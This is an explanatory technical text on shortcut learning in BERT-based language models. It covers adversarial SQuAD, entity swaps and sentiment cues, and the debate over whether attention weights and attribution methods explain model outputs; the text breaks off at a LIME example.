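BERT scores higher than people on SQuAD, but it may not understand the passages any better. People lose points mostly over where an answer ends, and a model can gain those points by learning the annotators' habits.

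### Where encoders stand in 2026

BERT-based models now compete with large language models (LLMs), which write out the entities they find as text. Which type does better at entity recognition depends mostly on whether the LLM was trained on the task.

*BERT-based Models vs. Large Language Models for Low-Resource Named Entity Recognition* (Ingle, Ghode et al., 2026) compares the two kinds of model on 500 sentences of Marathi, an Indian language with few labelled datasets. MahaBERT, a BERT model pre-trained on Marathi, reached an F1 of 0.91 after fine-tuning. The best LLM, Gemini, reached 0.69. It found 85% of the entity tokens but also labelled many ordinary words as entities, so its precision was only 0.61. The comparison favours MahaBERT because the LLMs received only an instruction and no labelled examples. The LLMs may also have scored lower because they can skip or merge tokens when they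 have to label every one.

*Fine-Grained Japanese Clinical Named Entity Recognition* (Han, Yagahara and colleagues, 2026) tested LLMs with and without fine-tuning. The task was to identify 113 kinds of entity in Japanese case reports, with distinctions such as whether a finding concerned the patient or someone else. Two BERT models scored 0.836 and 0.841 on a relaxed F1 that accepts partly matching phrases. Without training on the task, the best of nine LLMs scored 0.337. After fine-tuning on the same 1,672 sentences as BERT, all eight LLMs with at least 13 billion parameters outscored both BERT models, at 0.882 to 0.914. The smallest of the eight has roughly a hundred times as many parameters as BERT-base. A fine-tuned LLM with 1.8 billion parameters scored 0.833, slightly below both BERT models.

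Even these scores depended on the output token limit, which has little to do with finding entities. The test sentences contain about 35 annotated mentions each, so an LLM has to write a long list, and a limit of 900 tokens cut some lists short. BERT avoids this problem because it labels the input directly. Raising the limit improved the fine-tuned LLMs' F1 by 0.052 to 0.085, about as much as their whole advantage over BERT.

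On English news text, the gap between fine-tuned LLMs and older systems is small. In *Assessment of Generative Named Entity Recognition*, Zhan, Wang and Huang (2026) fine-tuned eight LLMs with 3 to 9 billion parameters. The best, LLaMA3.1-8B, scored 93.85 on CoNLL-2003, compared with 91.70 for a plain BERT tagger and 93.64 for the strongest older system in the comparison. (The BERT score is about a point below what Devlin and colleagues reported for BERT-large.) On GENIA, a set of biomedical texts in which one entity can contain another, the best LLM scored 79.73 and a BERT-based system scored 83.75. When LLaMA3.1-8B had to give the exact character positions of each entity, its CoNLL-2003 score fell to 63.22.

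Practitioners have moved towards LLMs partly for convenience. *Automated Materials Data and Knowledge Extraction* (Kamatchi Sundaram, Prusty and Batra, 2026), a review of data extraction for materials science, describes encoders as more robust than hand-written rules but dependent on labelled data for each task, whereas LLMs can extract structured records with little or no task-specific training. Encoders remain competitive where labelled examples exist and a small model is an advantage.

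### How two models can earn the same score differently

Suppose some cue, such as sharing words with the question, points to the right answer in a proportion $s$ of the test examples. If a model is right on a proportion $a$ of those examples and $b$ of the others, its accuracy is

$$A=sa+(1-s)b$$

In a hypothetical test set, a cue points to the right answer in 90% of examples and is misleading in the other 10%. A model that is 92% accurate on both groups scores 92% overall. A model that is 98% accurate on the first group but only 38% accurate on the second also scores 92%. Overall scores on any test set with this mix of examples cannot distinguish the two models.

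A cue of this kind is a shortcut if it lets a model predict the right label in a dataset without the understanding the task is meant to test. Researchers look for shortcuts by building a test in which the cue points to a wrong answer. In the example, one model would still score 92% on such a test, and the other would score 38%.

When researchers edit an input to test a model, they need to know the correct answer after the edit. If the edit shouldn't affect the answer, a model can fail by changing its output. If the edit changes the answer in a definite way, a model can fail by keeping its output the same. Image classifiers are notorious for changing their output after tiny changes to the pixels. In question answering, the more striking fault was that models ignored changes in meaning.

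### Adding a misleading sentence

*Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (Jia and Liang, 2017) added a sentence to the end of SQuAD passages that resembled the question but didn't answer it. A program altered the question by replacing nouns and adjectives with opposites, and names and numbers with similar ones. It then picked a fake answer of the right type and used about 50 hand-written rules to combine the altered question and fake answer into a statement. Crowdworkers corrected the grammar and threw out sentences that contradicted the real answer. For example, the question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" led to the sentence "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."

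Jia and Liang tested 16 published models, all older than BERT. Average F1 fell from 75.4 to 36.4 when they added to each passage whichever approved sentence lowered the model's score most. For the four models they studied most closely, 96.6% of the new errors were answers taken from the added sentence.

People lost 13.1 points on the same test, but mostly because each question had up to five versions and at least one group was likely to answer one incorrectly. When Jia and Liang added only one approved sentence, chosen at random, human F1 fell by just 3.4 points, from 92.6 to 89.2.

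BERT-based models do better than older models when an irrelevant sentence is added to the passage, but they are still vulnerable to it. In *Connecting Attributions and QA Model Behavior on Realistic Counterfactuals*, Ye, Nair and Durrett (2021) trained a RoBERTa model that scored 92.2 on the normal SQuAD development set and 68.0 on adversarial SQuAD, which came out of Jia and Liang's work. The highest score among the 16 older models was 46.6 with the most damaging sentence and 56.0 with a random one. The size of RoBERTa's drop is approximate because Jia and Liang made their test from a sample of 1,000 development questions. Even so, the normal score alone gives little indication that an irrelevant sentence could lower the model's score by about 24 points.

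These results show that the models depend heavily on resemblance to the question, but not how they compute it. For example, a model asked about common punishments in the UK and Ireland might answer "exile" after the sentence "A rare punishment in the US and Scotland is exile" is added to the passage. The same wrong answer could come from a model that never compares the country names, a step the task needs, or from one that compares them too loosely and accepts "US" as close enough to "UK". The second explanation is quite possible because Jia and Liang's program deliberately chose replacement names with similar word vectors.

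Some failures don't reveal a cue that a person could name. In another test, a program searched for ten-word strings that damaged a particular model. It drew on common words and words from the question and ignored grammar. The average F1 of four models fell to 6.7. A string that reduced a single BiDAF model to 4.8 left an ensemble of BiDAF models at 46.4, so much of the damage was specific to one set of weights. The grammatical sentences worked almost as well on models they hadn't been chosen for. The models therefore share a weakness to text that resembles the question, but each also has weaknesses of its own.

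### Does retraining remove the shortcut?

To make BiDAF more robust, Jia and Liang added misleading sentences to its training data, and its F1 on the adversarial test rose from 34.8 to 70.4. They then moved the misleading sentence from the end of the passage to the start and drew the fake answers from a new list. On this version, the retrained model scored 39.2, only slightly better than the 34.3 of a model without the extra training. It had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and to avoid the fake answers it had seen in training.

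Wang and Bansal (2018), in *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training*, removed both of these new cues. They inserted the misleading sentences at random places and drew the fake answers from all SQuAD answers of the same type. (This is Mohit Bansal again.) Their model was a stronger version of BiDAF, and the altered examples made up 20% of its training data. The F1 scores were:

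| Training data | Normal SQuAD | Misleading sentence last | Misleading sentence first | Sentence first, new fake answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD only | 84.65 | 42.45 | 41.46 | 41.96 |
| With Jia and Liang's sentences | 83.76 | 79.55 | 51.96 | 46.85 |
| With varied sentences | 83.49 | 76.95 | 77.45 | 77.06 |

With varied training, the model remained accurate on every version of the test, but it scored about one point lower on normal SQuAD. All the versions came from the same basic method, so the results don't show whether the model would resist a different kind of distraction.

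Wang and Bansal also gave the model information about which words in the passage were synonyms or antonyms of words in the question. With ordinary training, this raised F1 on the adversarial test only from 42.45 to 44.60. With the varied training, it raised F1 from 76.95 to 78.91, and the score on normal SQuAD recovered to 84.49. In ordinary SQuAD, the answer usually sits in a sentence that resembles the question, so ignoring antonyms during training rarely hurts the model's performance.

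The original failures show what a model learned from a dataset in which a simpler comparison nearly always worked. They don't prove that its architecture is incapable of making the right comparison.

### Answers in the first sentence, and questions in two steps

A model can also use an answer's position in the passage as a shortcut. In the SQuAD development set, 3,637 of the 10,570 answers (34%) are in the first sentence. The answer to the detention question is one of them, so a model that tends to answer from the first sentence would have an advantage on that question.

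*Look at the First Sentence* (2020) describes an experiment in which researchers kept only those SQuAD training examples whose answer was in one particular sentence, such as the first, and trained BiDAF, BERT and XLNet on them. The models became biased towards that position. The problem was somewhat milder for XLNet, a Transformer that represents how far apart two tokens are, whereas BERT uses absolute positions. When the researchers shuffled the sentences of each training passage, so that position no longer predicted where the answer was, the models recovered most of their performance, even though the questions and answers were the same.

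The experiment shows that BERT will learn to use position if position reliably predicts the answer. Position is a much weaker predictor in ordinary SQuAD, and the experiment doesn't show how much a normally trained model uses it.

Questions in the HotpotQA dataset are supposed to require facts from two paragraphs, but Sewon Min and colleagues showed in 2019 that a BERT-based model could answer many of them by reading each paragraph separately. For example, if a question asks for a year and a paragraph mentions only one, the model doesn't need to work out which event the question is about. A good HotpotQA score is therefore weak evidence that a model combined two facts.

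Ye and colleagues tested whether models combine the facts in a passage. One of their questions asks whether two astronauts, Ulrich Walter and Léopold Eyharts, were both from Germany. The passage describes Walter as German and Eyharts as a member of the French Air Force. Using either "French" or "German" in each description gives four versions of the passage. A model that compares the nationalities should answer "yes" only to the version that uses "German" in both.

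For another question, about two films that were both documentaries, Ye and colleagues replaced "documentary" with "romance" in one description, in the other, and in both. Their RoBERTa model, which had an F1 of 77.2 on HotpotQA, answered "yes" every time. Its correct answer to the original question therefore didn't depend on the word that made the answer correct. The films' titles or the wording of the question may have been enough to produce a "yes", but these edits can't determine which. (Ye and colleagues used such sets mainly to grade methods of explaining a model.)

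### Recognising a name or reading the sentence

In named entity recognition, a model can use the name itself or the words around it. In "Nicholas Romanov abdicated the throne in 1917", both indicate a person, because Nicholas is a common first name and only a person can abdicate.

Agarwal, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretability Analysis for Named Entity Recognition to Understand System Predictions*, measured how far each kind of evidence goes on its own. They fine-tuned BERT-large normally, then on isolated words, then on the context without the word it had to label. For comparison, they also built a simple table that gives each word the label it had most often in the training data. These are the F1 scores on three test sets:

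| System | CoNLL-2003 | Wikipedia | MUC-6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table of known words | 67.7 | 39.8 | 65.2 |
| BERT, word only | 80.3 | 58.0 | 76.5 |
| BERT, context only | 51.6 | 52.2 | 73.5 |
| BERT, word and context | 92.5 | 75.2 | 96.7 |

A program that only looks words up in a table of known words can achieve more than two thirds of BERT's score on CoNLL-2003. Even without context, BERT can also recognise many names that never occur in the labelled data, because pre-training has given them vectors similar to those of names that do.

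The Wikipedia column shows how models trained on CoNLL-2003 news text perform on other material. (For MUC-6, Agarwal and colleagues trained new models.) On Wikipedia, the full model loses 17 points and the word-only model loses 22. The context-only model does no worse than before, although its score was already poor. Names seem to be better evidence than context on familiar text, but they don't transfer as well.

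Older networks sometimes use context better than BERT. An LSTM given only the surrounding words scored 59.8 on CoNLL-2003, 8 points more than context-only BERT, though it did much worse on Wikipedia text.

Names may simply be good evidence of an entity's type. Agarwal and colleagues found some support for this when they removed the names from sentences that the context-only LSTM had got wrong and showed them to people. In most cases, people couldn't work out the type either. "X said on Tuesday", for example, could be about a person, a company or a government. A system that knows many names is using a sensible method, and it takes a "shortcut" only when it ignores context that makes the type clear. People did work out the type in some of the sentences, so the LSTM had missed such context there.

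The word-only and context-only systems are separate models, each with its own fine-tuning, so their scores show how much evidence each source contains but not how the full model weighs the two. The full model could get the same score whether it ignores context whenever it recognises a name or always combines the name with its context.

The same question applies to LLMs, which were trained on so much text that they may have memorised many test names and their types. Zhan and colleagues replaced labels such as "person" with arbitrary symbols to see whether LLMs were repeating memorised pairs of names and labels. They concluded that memorised pairs were not the main source of the models' ability. The test rules out a very literal kind of memorisation, but when the instructions explain what each symbol stands for, a model that has memorised that Nicholas Romanov was a person can output the new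 symbol without using the sentence.

### Swapping the entities in a relation

Names should matter less in relation extraction. Whether a sentence states that someone lived in a city depends on the rest of the sentence, so replacing the city with a similar one should not change the relation.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *On Robustness and Bias Analysis of BERT-based Relation Extraction*, tested BERT-base on edited sentences. They used CheckList, a toolkit that generates edited test inputs, to replace entities with others of the same type. For example, they changed "New York City" to "Yaletown" in a sentence about Tom Hanks living there in 1979. In a separate test, they kept the entities and replaced words between them with similar words, such as "Stop" for "Station". A manual check of 200 edited sentences found only two with a wrong label.

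On TACRED, F1 fell from 67.5 to 57.8 with new entities and to 60.4 with new words between them. On Wiki80, a dataset with 80 relations, it fell from 86.2 to 78.4 and 81.6, respectively. BERT was more sensitive to the names than to the wording that expresses the relation, at least for edits of this size. The comparison is slightly uneven, because "Yaletown" is a much rarer word than "Stop", and a model might do worse on an unfamiliar name without having memorised anything about the familiar one.

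Names could give a model a shortcut in at least two ways. The model could have learned facts about particular entities, such as a link between Hanks and New York. It could also use the entities' types, since a person and a city mentioned in the same sentence are often linked by residence. Replacing names with others of the same type tests only for the first shortcut. In 2020, Hao Peng and colleagues found that context was the main source of evidence but that models also relied heavily on names, mostly for type information. In the same year, Shachar Rosenman and colleagues collected real sentences that contained entities of suitable types and a phrase expressing the relation, but in which the relation didn't hold between the marked pair. Strong TACRED models often predicted the relation anyway.

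A model that checks only for a person, a city and the words "lived in" would be right about most of the sentences in its training data. But given "Hanks met his brother, who lived in New York", it would wrongly record Hanks in a database as a resident of New York.

Li and colleagues also retrained BERT on examples with swapped entities, with mixed results. On TACRED, its score on swapped sentences rose from 57.8 to 64.6, but its score on the original sentences fell from 67.5 to 64.3. This closed the gap between the two tests, at the expense of a drop about as large as the gain a good new architecture might bring. The score on the original sentences may have fallen because some of the discarded knowledge about names had been useful on TACRED. On Wiki80, the same training lowered that score by only 0.3 points and brought the score on swapped sentences to 85.5.

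They also attacked BERT more aggressively, using a program that searched for the synonym replacements most likely to change the output. This cut F1 on TACRED to 37.7. After training on such attacks, BERT unexpectedly scored higher on the attacked sentences (72.1) than on the originals (65.9). The sentences chosen for attack may have been easier, or the model may have learned to recognise traces of the attack, as BiDAF learned to skip the last sentence. Neither explanation would mean that BERT had become better at recognising relations.

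### Cues for sentiment

Words can correlate with an opinion without expressing it, even in sentiment analysis, which seems to leave the least room for shortcuts because words like "awful" are real evidence of a negative opinion. In *CausalSent Interpretable Sentiment Classification with RieszNet*, Frees and Pollack (2025) studied the word "love" in IMDB film reviews. Reviews that contain it have an 18.4% higher chance of being positive. In one negative review that contains it, the reviewer complains about an actor who is "happily surprised by the girl he loves", where the word describes the plot.

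Frees and Pollack tried to separate the effect of the word from everything that tends to accompany it. Let $Y$ be 1 for a positive review and 0 for a negative one, let $T$ be 1 if the review contains "love" and 0 if not, and let $X$ be the rest of the text. They wanted the average of

$$E[Y\mid X,T=1]-E[Y\mid X,T=0]$$

over all reviews, which is the difference the word makes when the other words stay the same. They estimated it at 2.9%. Most of the original 18.4% would then come from other features of reviews that mention love. A classifier that gave the word its full statistical weight would overrate it about sixfold.

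This is hard to estimate because two long reviews almost never match in every word but one. To check their method, Frees and Pollack put the word "artichoke" at the front of some reviews and changed labels at random to give it a known effect, which the method recovered fairly well. They concede that real reviews violate some of the method's assumptions. The estimate describes the reviews and their labels, not any particular BERT model. It can identify a misleading pattern in the data, but finding out whether a given model relies on that pattern requires a separate test.

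Marco Tulio Ribeiro and colleagues developed CheckList in 2020 and used it to write simple test cases for sentiment models, much as programmers write tests for software. For example, changing a person's name in a review shouldn't change the output, and "not good" shouldn't count as praise. They found failures in commercial systems and in BERT and RoBERTa models with high accuracy on SST-2. Each failure is easy to understand and gives a developer something to fix, but a failure on "not good" doesn't show whether the model misreads "not" everywhere or only in certain constructions.

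In another 2020 paper, Divyansh Kaushik and colleagues had people rewrite IMDB reviews, changing as little as possible while turning a positive review into a negative one or the reverse. Words that merely accompany an opinion, such as the film's genre, therefore stayed the same while the label changed. Classifiers trained on the original reviews did worse on the rewritten ones, though BERT lost much less accuracy than simpler models. Training on both kinds of review removed most of the difference. As with the misleading sentences in SQuAD, the added training examples worked against cues they made useless, but they would not have worked against a cue that still matched the label after rewriting.

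## Do attention weights show what the model relied on?

Edited test examples can reveal that a model relied on a misleading cue, but someone has to think of the cue first. Attention weights seemed to offer an easier method. Every head in BERT produces a table of them, and each weight has an exact meaning, which is the share given to one token's vector in updating another's. A developer can colour the words by weight and get a picture that looks like an explanation. If "waste" is highlighted in a negative film review, most people will assume that the word decided the output.

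The table does not support that assumption. A weight describes one step in the computation, and a token with a large weight at that step may still have little effect on the output.

### Patterns in BERT's attention

Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, treated each of the 144 heads of pre-trained BERT-base as a tiny grammar program. Given a word, the program's answer is whichever other word gets the most weight. They scored these answers on newspaper sentences with grammatical annotations, and compared them with the best fixed-distance guess, such as always choosing the word two places to the left. These are some of the accuracies, in percent:

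| Relation | Best head | Fixed-distance guess |
|---|---|---|
| Determiner and its noun | 94.3 | 51.7 |
| Direct object and its verb | 86.8 | 40.0 |
| Preposition and its object | 76.3 | 34.6 |
| Noun and a noun that modifies it | 70.4 | 70.2 |
| Subject and its verb | 58.5 | 45.5 |
| All relations, one head | 34.5 | 26.3 |

The head that links direct objects to their verbs is striking because nobody trained BERT to do this. Another head linked mentions of a person or thing to earlier mentions of it (coreference) with 65% accuracy, compared with 27% for picking the nearest mention and 69% for a simple rule-based system. But for many relations no head did well, and no single head did well at grammar as a whole. A small classifier that combined the attention weights of all the heads with ordinary word vectors found the right grammatical parent for 77% of words, so the grammatical information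 is spread over many heads.

Most of the weight goes to tokens that have nothing to do with grammar. In layers 6 to 10, over half of it falls on the separator token, which occurs twice in a typical input of 128 tokens and would get 1.6% if the weights were equal. Clark and colleagues suspect that attending to the separator is a "no-op" for a head whose function doesn't apply to a word, since the weights must still add up to 1. In the direct-object head, for example, words that aren't nouns put most of their weight on the separator. Clark and colleagues also considered whether the separator collects a summary of the text. Its own attention should then spread over the whole text, but more than 90% of it goes to the two separators.

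Clark and colleagues checked this with gradients, which measure how much a tiny change in each attention weight would change the model's output. From layer 5 on, the gradients for attention to the separator are very small. Some of BERT's largest attention weights are therefore among those that matter least, so a weight's size is not a reliable measure of its importance.

Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues (2019), in *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT*, looked at BERT-base after fine-tuning on seven tasks, including sentiment analysis. They found the same five patterns again and again:

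- vertical stripes, where all tokens put their weight on the classification or separator token
- diagonals, where each token puts its weight on the one before or after it
- a mixture of stripes and diagonals
- blocks, where the weight stays within one of two sentences
- irregular maps that vary with the input

Kovaleva and colleagues sorted about 400 attention maps by hand and trained an image classifier to sort the rest. Only the irregular maps seemed likely to capture grammar or meaning beyond which words are neighbours. These made up between 32% and 61% of heads, depending on the task, which they stress is an upper limit. They also found that heads linking subjects to verbs were mostly diagonal. Related words are often next to each other in English, so these heads may reflect only position.

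In their sentiment results, the classification token's largest attention weight in the last layer went, on average, to the separator. This is a problem for heatmaps because the output head reads only the classification token, so these weights seem the natural place to look for the decisive words.

Even an attention head with a clear meaning may be irrelevant to the task. Two heads linked words such as "agitated" and "he" in "He was becoming agitated", but switching off either one did not lower accuracy on any of the tasks.

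### The dispute over attention as explanation

The best-known argument about attention began with bidirectional LSTMs, an older kind of network than BERT. A bidirectional LSTM reads a text word by word in both directions and produces a hidden state for each word. A single attention layer then takes a weighted average of these states, and the model computes its output from the resulting vector. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) reasoned that if the weights explain the output, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and very different weights should lead to a different output.

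The first test compared the weights with gradients for the input words and with the change in output after deleting each word. Agreement was measured with Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. If there are no ties, the share of word pairs that both rankings put in the same order is $(1+\tau)/2$. For film reviews, $\tau$ between weights and gradients averaged 0.37, so the rankings agreed on roughly two thirds of pairs, compared with half by chance. For questions about CNN news articles, it averaged 0.20, or 60% of pairs.

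Jain and Wallace suspected that the LSTM caused the low $\tau$. The hidden state at "waste" can contain information from every other word in the review, so a weight on that state isn't a weight on the word. When they replaced the LSTM with a simple layer that processes each word separately, $\tau$ rose to about 0.65 for film reviews and 0.48 for the CNN questions. They also concede that gradients and deletions are not ground truth for what a model relied on, although the two generally agreed with each other better than either did with attention.

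In the second test, Jain and Wallace kept the trained network fixed and changed only the attention weights. Shuffling the weights at random often made little difference to the output. They then searched, for each text, for weights as different as possible from the originals that changed the output by at most 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). In one negative review, the original weights favoured "waste" and the altered ones favoured "was", but the model's output was 0.01 both times. A heatmap of the altered weights would therefore give readers a different and implausible explanation. One exception was hospital notes of patients with diabetes, where altering the weights did change the output, probably because a few words determine it.

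Some of the altered heatmaps for question answering are weaker evidence against attention as an explanation than they seem. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) reproduces an example in which the weight moves to the place John travelled to, which is irrelevant to the question, while the answer stays almost the same. But Sandra and John both travel to the garden in the passage, so the weight has moved from one occurrence of the word "garden" to another.

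Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, used a less demanding standard. They asked only whether the weights rank the hidden states entering the attention layer by importance to the model's decision, not how those states relate to the original words. They tested topic and review-rating classifiers with recurrent layers, convolutions over neighbouring words, or neither. In each test, they set certain weights to zero, rescaled the rest to add up to 1 and checked whether the model's decision changed.

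Removing the item with the highest weight usually affected the output more than removing a random one, but it rarely changed the decision. Serrano and Smith then removed items in order of weight until the decision flipped. This took fewer removals than a random order, but often more than an order based on gradients. In 10 of the 16 models with recurrent or convolutional layers, the gradient order required fewer removals than the attention order for more than half of the test texts. They concluded that attention is a noisy guide to importance. Their result is harder to dismiss than a low $\tau$ because they tested each ranking by its effect on the model's decision.

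### Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply

In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) used the same kind of LSTM. They found the weak correlations convincing but objected to the altered weights. A trained network computes its attention weights from the text, using parameters learned together with all the others. Jain and Wallace instead chose new weights separately for each text, without showing that any trained model would produce them. The average film review has 179 words and the model outputs a single number, so unsurprisingly other weights can lead to the same number.

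Wiegreffe and Pinter first checked whether the models needed attention at all by training them with equal weights for every word. On two news-sorting tasks, F1 hardly changed (0.964 against 0.960 on one, 0.942 against 0.934 on the other). Altering the weights can't be expected to change the output much on such tasks, so they excluded both. Attention appears to matter more when a model has to compare two texts. *Attention, please! A survey of Neural Attention Models in Deep Learning* (2021) reports that weights were essential in such tasks, and Wiegreffe and Pinter cite the CNN questions, where shuffled weights did not give the same output as easily.

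Wiegreffe and Pinter then trained a complete second model to imitate the first one's outputs $\hat{y}_b$ while moving away from its weights $\alpha_b$. For each text, training minimised

$$\text{TVD}(\hat{y}_a,\hat{y}_b)-\lambda\,\text{KL}(\alpha_a\,\|\,\alpha_b)$$

The first term measures the difference between the outputs, the second measures the difference between the attention weights, and $\lambda$ sets how much the second counts. Such models exist. On film reviews, one had an F1 of 0.906, about the same as the original, although the distance between its weights and the original's was well over half the maximum possible. Its heatmaps were less extreme than Jain and Wallace's, which could put all the weight on one arbitrary word.

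In their last test, they gave the weights to a much simpler network that sees each word without its context. If the weights pick out informative words, they should help this network too. The F1 scores were:

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short reviews (SST) | Long reviews (IMDb) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
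| Original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Imitating model | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights were useful and the imitating model's mostly weren't (the anaemia result is an exception), which shows that trained attention isn't arbitrary. It doesn't quite show that the LSTM relied on the words with high weights, since a weight can mark a word as informative about the label while the LSTM gets the same information from a neighbouring hidden state. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) similarly found that in models trained to imitate others in this way, the weights still followed how much information each hidden state held about the output.

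"Attention is not Explanation" (Jain and Wallace) and "Attention is not not Explanation" (Wiegreffe and Pinter) disagree less than their titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter say that attention can provide a plausible explanation. They also say that the models they trained to imitate another model's predictions with different attention weights should concern anyone seeking the one faithful explanation, which is what Jain and Wallace wanted from the start.

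### What carries over to BERT

None of these experiments used a Transformer. In the networks they tested, the attention layer sits directly below the output, and everything the model has learned about the text must pass through one set of weights. BERT-base has 144 sets per token. Residual connections also carry each token's vector past the attention heads, and later layers can amplify or undo what a head has done. Changing one head's weights and seeing no effect would therefore say little about attention in BERT as a whole. The heatmap is also less well defined, because somebody has to choose a head or average over many of them. (Other methods follow the weights through all the layers and so turn them into a form of attribution.)

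Jain and Wallace's explanation for the weak correlations does apply to BERT, because from the second layer on, its heads average vectors that already contain information from other tokens. *Telling BERT's full story* (2020) measured this effect by drawing each head's map twice, once from the attention weights and once from how much each input word contributed to the result. In the second version, the stripes and diagonals that Kovaleva and colleagues had described largely gave way to irregular patterns, and blocks remained only up to layer 4. So a head that puts its weight on the next token's vector draws on a wider stretch of text than the weights show.

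### Different weights with the same output

There is also a mathematical reason to be cautious about BERT's attention weights. In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) call a head's attention weights identifiable if its output determines them uniquely. They proved that the weights are not identifiable when the text has more tokens than the head's value vectors have dimensions.

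Different attention weights can produce the same output. Suppose a head attends to three tokens whose values are the single numbers 1, 2 and 3. Weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 give an output of 0.2 + 1.2 + 0.6 = 2, and weights of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4 also give 2. The first set suggests that the middle token dominates and the second that it matters least, but the rest of the network receives the same number either way.

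In BERT-base, each value is a vector of 64 numbers. Take a SQuAD input of 384 tokens, and let $a$ be the 384 weights with which one head updates one token. The head's output is $aT$, where $T$ has one row per token, made by multiplying the token's value vector by the matrix that returns it to 768 numbers. A change $\tilde{a}$ in the weights goes unnoticed if

$$\tilde{a}T=0,\qquad \sum_j\tilde{a}_j=0,\qquad a+\tilde{a}\geq 0$$

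Because each row of $T$ comes from only 64 numbers, $T$ has rank at most 64, so the first condition gives at most 64 independent equations for 384 unknowns. The weights can therefore vary in at least 384 − 64 = 320 dimensions without changing the output. The second condition, that the weights sum to 1, removes one more dimension, leaving at least 319. The third condition is that no weight is negative. Softmax weights are always above zero, so small enough changes still satisfy it. The same is true of BERT-large, whose heads are also of size 64.

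The proof guarantees that other weights exist, but not that they look very different. If nearly all the weight is on one token, the other weights are close to zero and there may be little room to change them. The proof also takes the weights as given, much as Jain and Wallace did, without considering how the head computes them. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) points out that a head can't produce every possible set of weights from its queries and keys, so the size of the key vectors matters too. For inputs of up to 64 tokens, the bound is zero, so the proof doesn't guarantee that other weights exist. Most one-sentence film reviews are that short, but most questions with their passages are longer.

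Brunner and colleagues suggest removing the part of the attention weights that has no effect, and they call the remainder effective attention. It matched the original weights for short Wikipedia texts but resembled them less and less as the length approached 128 tokens. The large weights on the separator in the middle layers disappeared, which supports the no-op theory. Effective attention is harder to read as shares because it can be negative and needn't add up to 1. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) proposes a variant that is also unique, but whose weights are never negative and add up to 1.

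### Counting the size of the vectors

Goro Kobayashi and colleagues made a simpler correction in 2020. A head multiplies each weight by a vector, so a large weight on a short vector adds little. They therefore measured the length of the product,

$$\|\alpha_{ij}f(x_j)\|=\alpha_{ij}\,\|f(x_j)\|$$

where $\alpha_{ij}$ is the weight that token $i$ gives to token $j$, and $f(x_j)$ is token $j$'s vector after the head's value and output matrices. With made-up numbers, a separator with a weight of 0.9 and a vector of length 0.1 contributes 0.09. A word with a weight of 0.1 and a vector of length 2 contributes 0.2, more than twice as much. They found that BERT's vectors for the separator and similar tokens are in fact short, so these tokens contribute far less than their weights suggest. *When BERT Plays the Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning* (2020) saw the same drop after correcting for length,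 and a larger share of heads then showed a plain diagonal pattern.

Gradients, effective attention and vector lengths thus all point to the same conclusion about the separator. They needn't agree about ordinary words. In the example with three tokens, the measures give:

| Token value | Attention weight | Effective attention | Weight × length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.29 | 1.2 |
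| 3 | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.6 |

Effective attention ranks the third token first, and the other two measures rank the second token first. All three describe the same head correctly, but they measure slightly different things. A vector's length also doesn't reflect its direction, so two long vectors that cancel each other out would both count as important. None of the three measures shows what later layers do with the head's output.

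### Reviews in 2026

Recent reviews mostly treat attention maps as a source of hypotheses. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, reject both "wholesale dismissal" and "uncritical acceptance" of attention as explanation. They argue that a map can suggest what a head does, but researchers have to change the head and observe the output before claiming that the model depends on it. Singh (2026), in *Not All Attention Is Equal*, warns that visible weights do not amount to a faithful causal explanation. He rates the standard Transformer 6 out of 10 for interpretability, but this is one person's estimate. Saha, Majumdar and Mitra (2022), in *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods*, a survey since extended to papers from 2025, still describe the question as a debate.

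Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues (2026) are more pessimistic in *LLMs Explain't*. They report that attention maps still looked linguistically structured after they shuffled the token vectors or added noise to the attention scores. They also argue that hidden states in deeper layers no longer correspond to individual tokens, because their similarity to the original token vectors drops substantially by the middle layers. Brunner and colleagues had found that a learned linear mapping could usually recover the original token, though less reliably in later layers. Both findings can be true, since a hidden state can differ greatly from the original token vector and still be mapped back to the token.

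Abdelhalim and colleagues give no figures for their attention experiments, so it is hard to tell how structured the disturbed maps were. Their warning applies mainly to judging attention maps by eye. It applies less to the direct-object head, because Clark and colleagues checked that head's choices against annotated sentences and found them correct more than twice as often as a fixed-distance guess.

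## Which words decided the output, and do the methods agree?

Attribution methods score each token by relating the input directly to the output, whereas an attention weight belongs to a single step inside the network. Some methods change the input and observe the output, while others calculate how the output would respond to a change. The best known are LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients. Each is precisely defined, but they can disagree about the same model output, sometimes even when none of them contains a mistake.

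### Scores from missing words

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which works with any classifier because it needs only the classifier's outputs. To explain one output, LIME makes many copies of the text with random words missing and runs the model on each copy. It then fits a simple formula that predicts these outputs by adding up one coefficient for every word present, giving more weight to copies closer to the original. Each word's coefficient is its score, and LIME usually keeps only the words with the largest scores.

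Suppose a sentiment model gives the text "not good" and its three shortened copies these made-up probabilities of being positive:

| Text | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|
| "not good" | 0.1 |
| "good" | 0.9 |
| "not" | 0.3 |
| (empty) | 0.5 |

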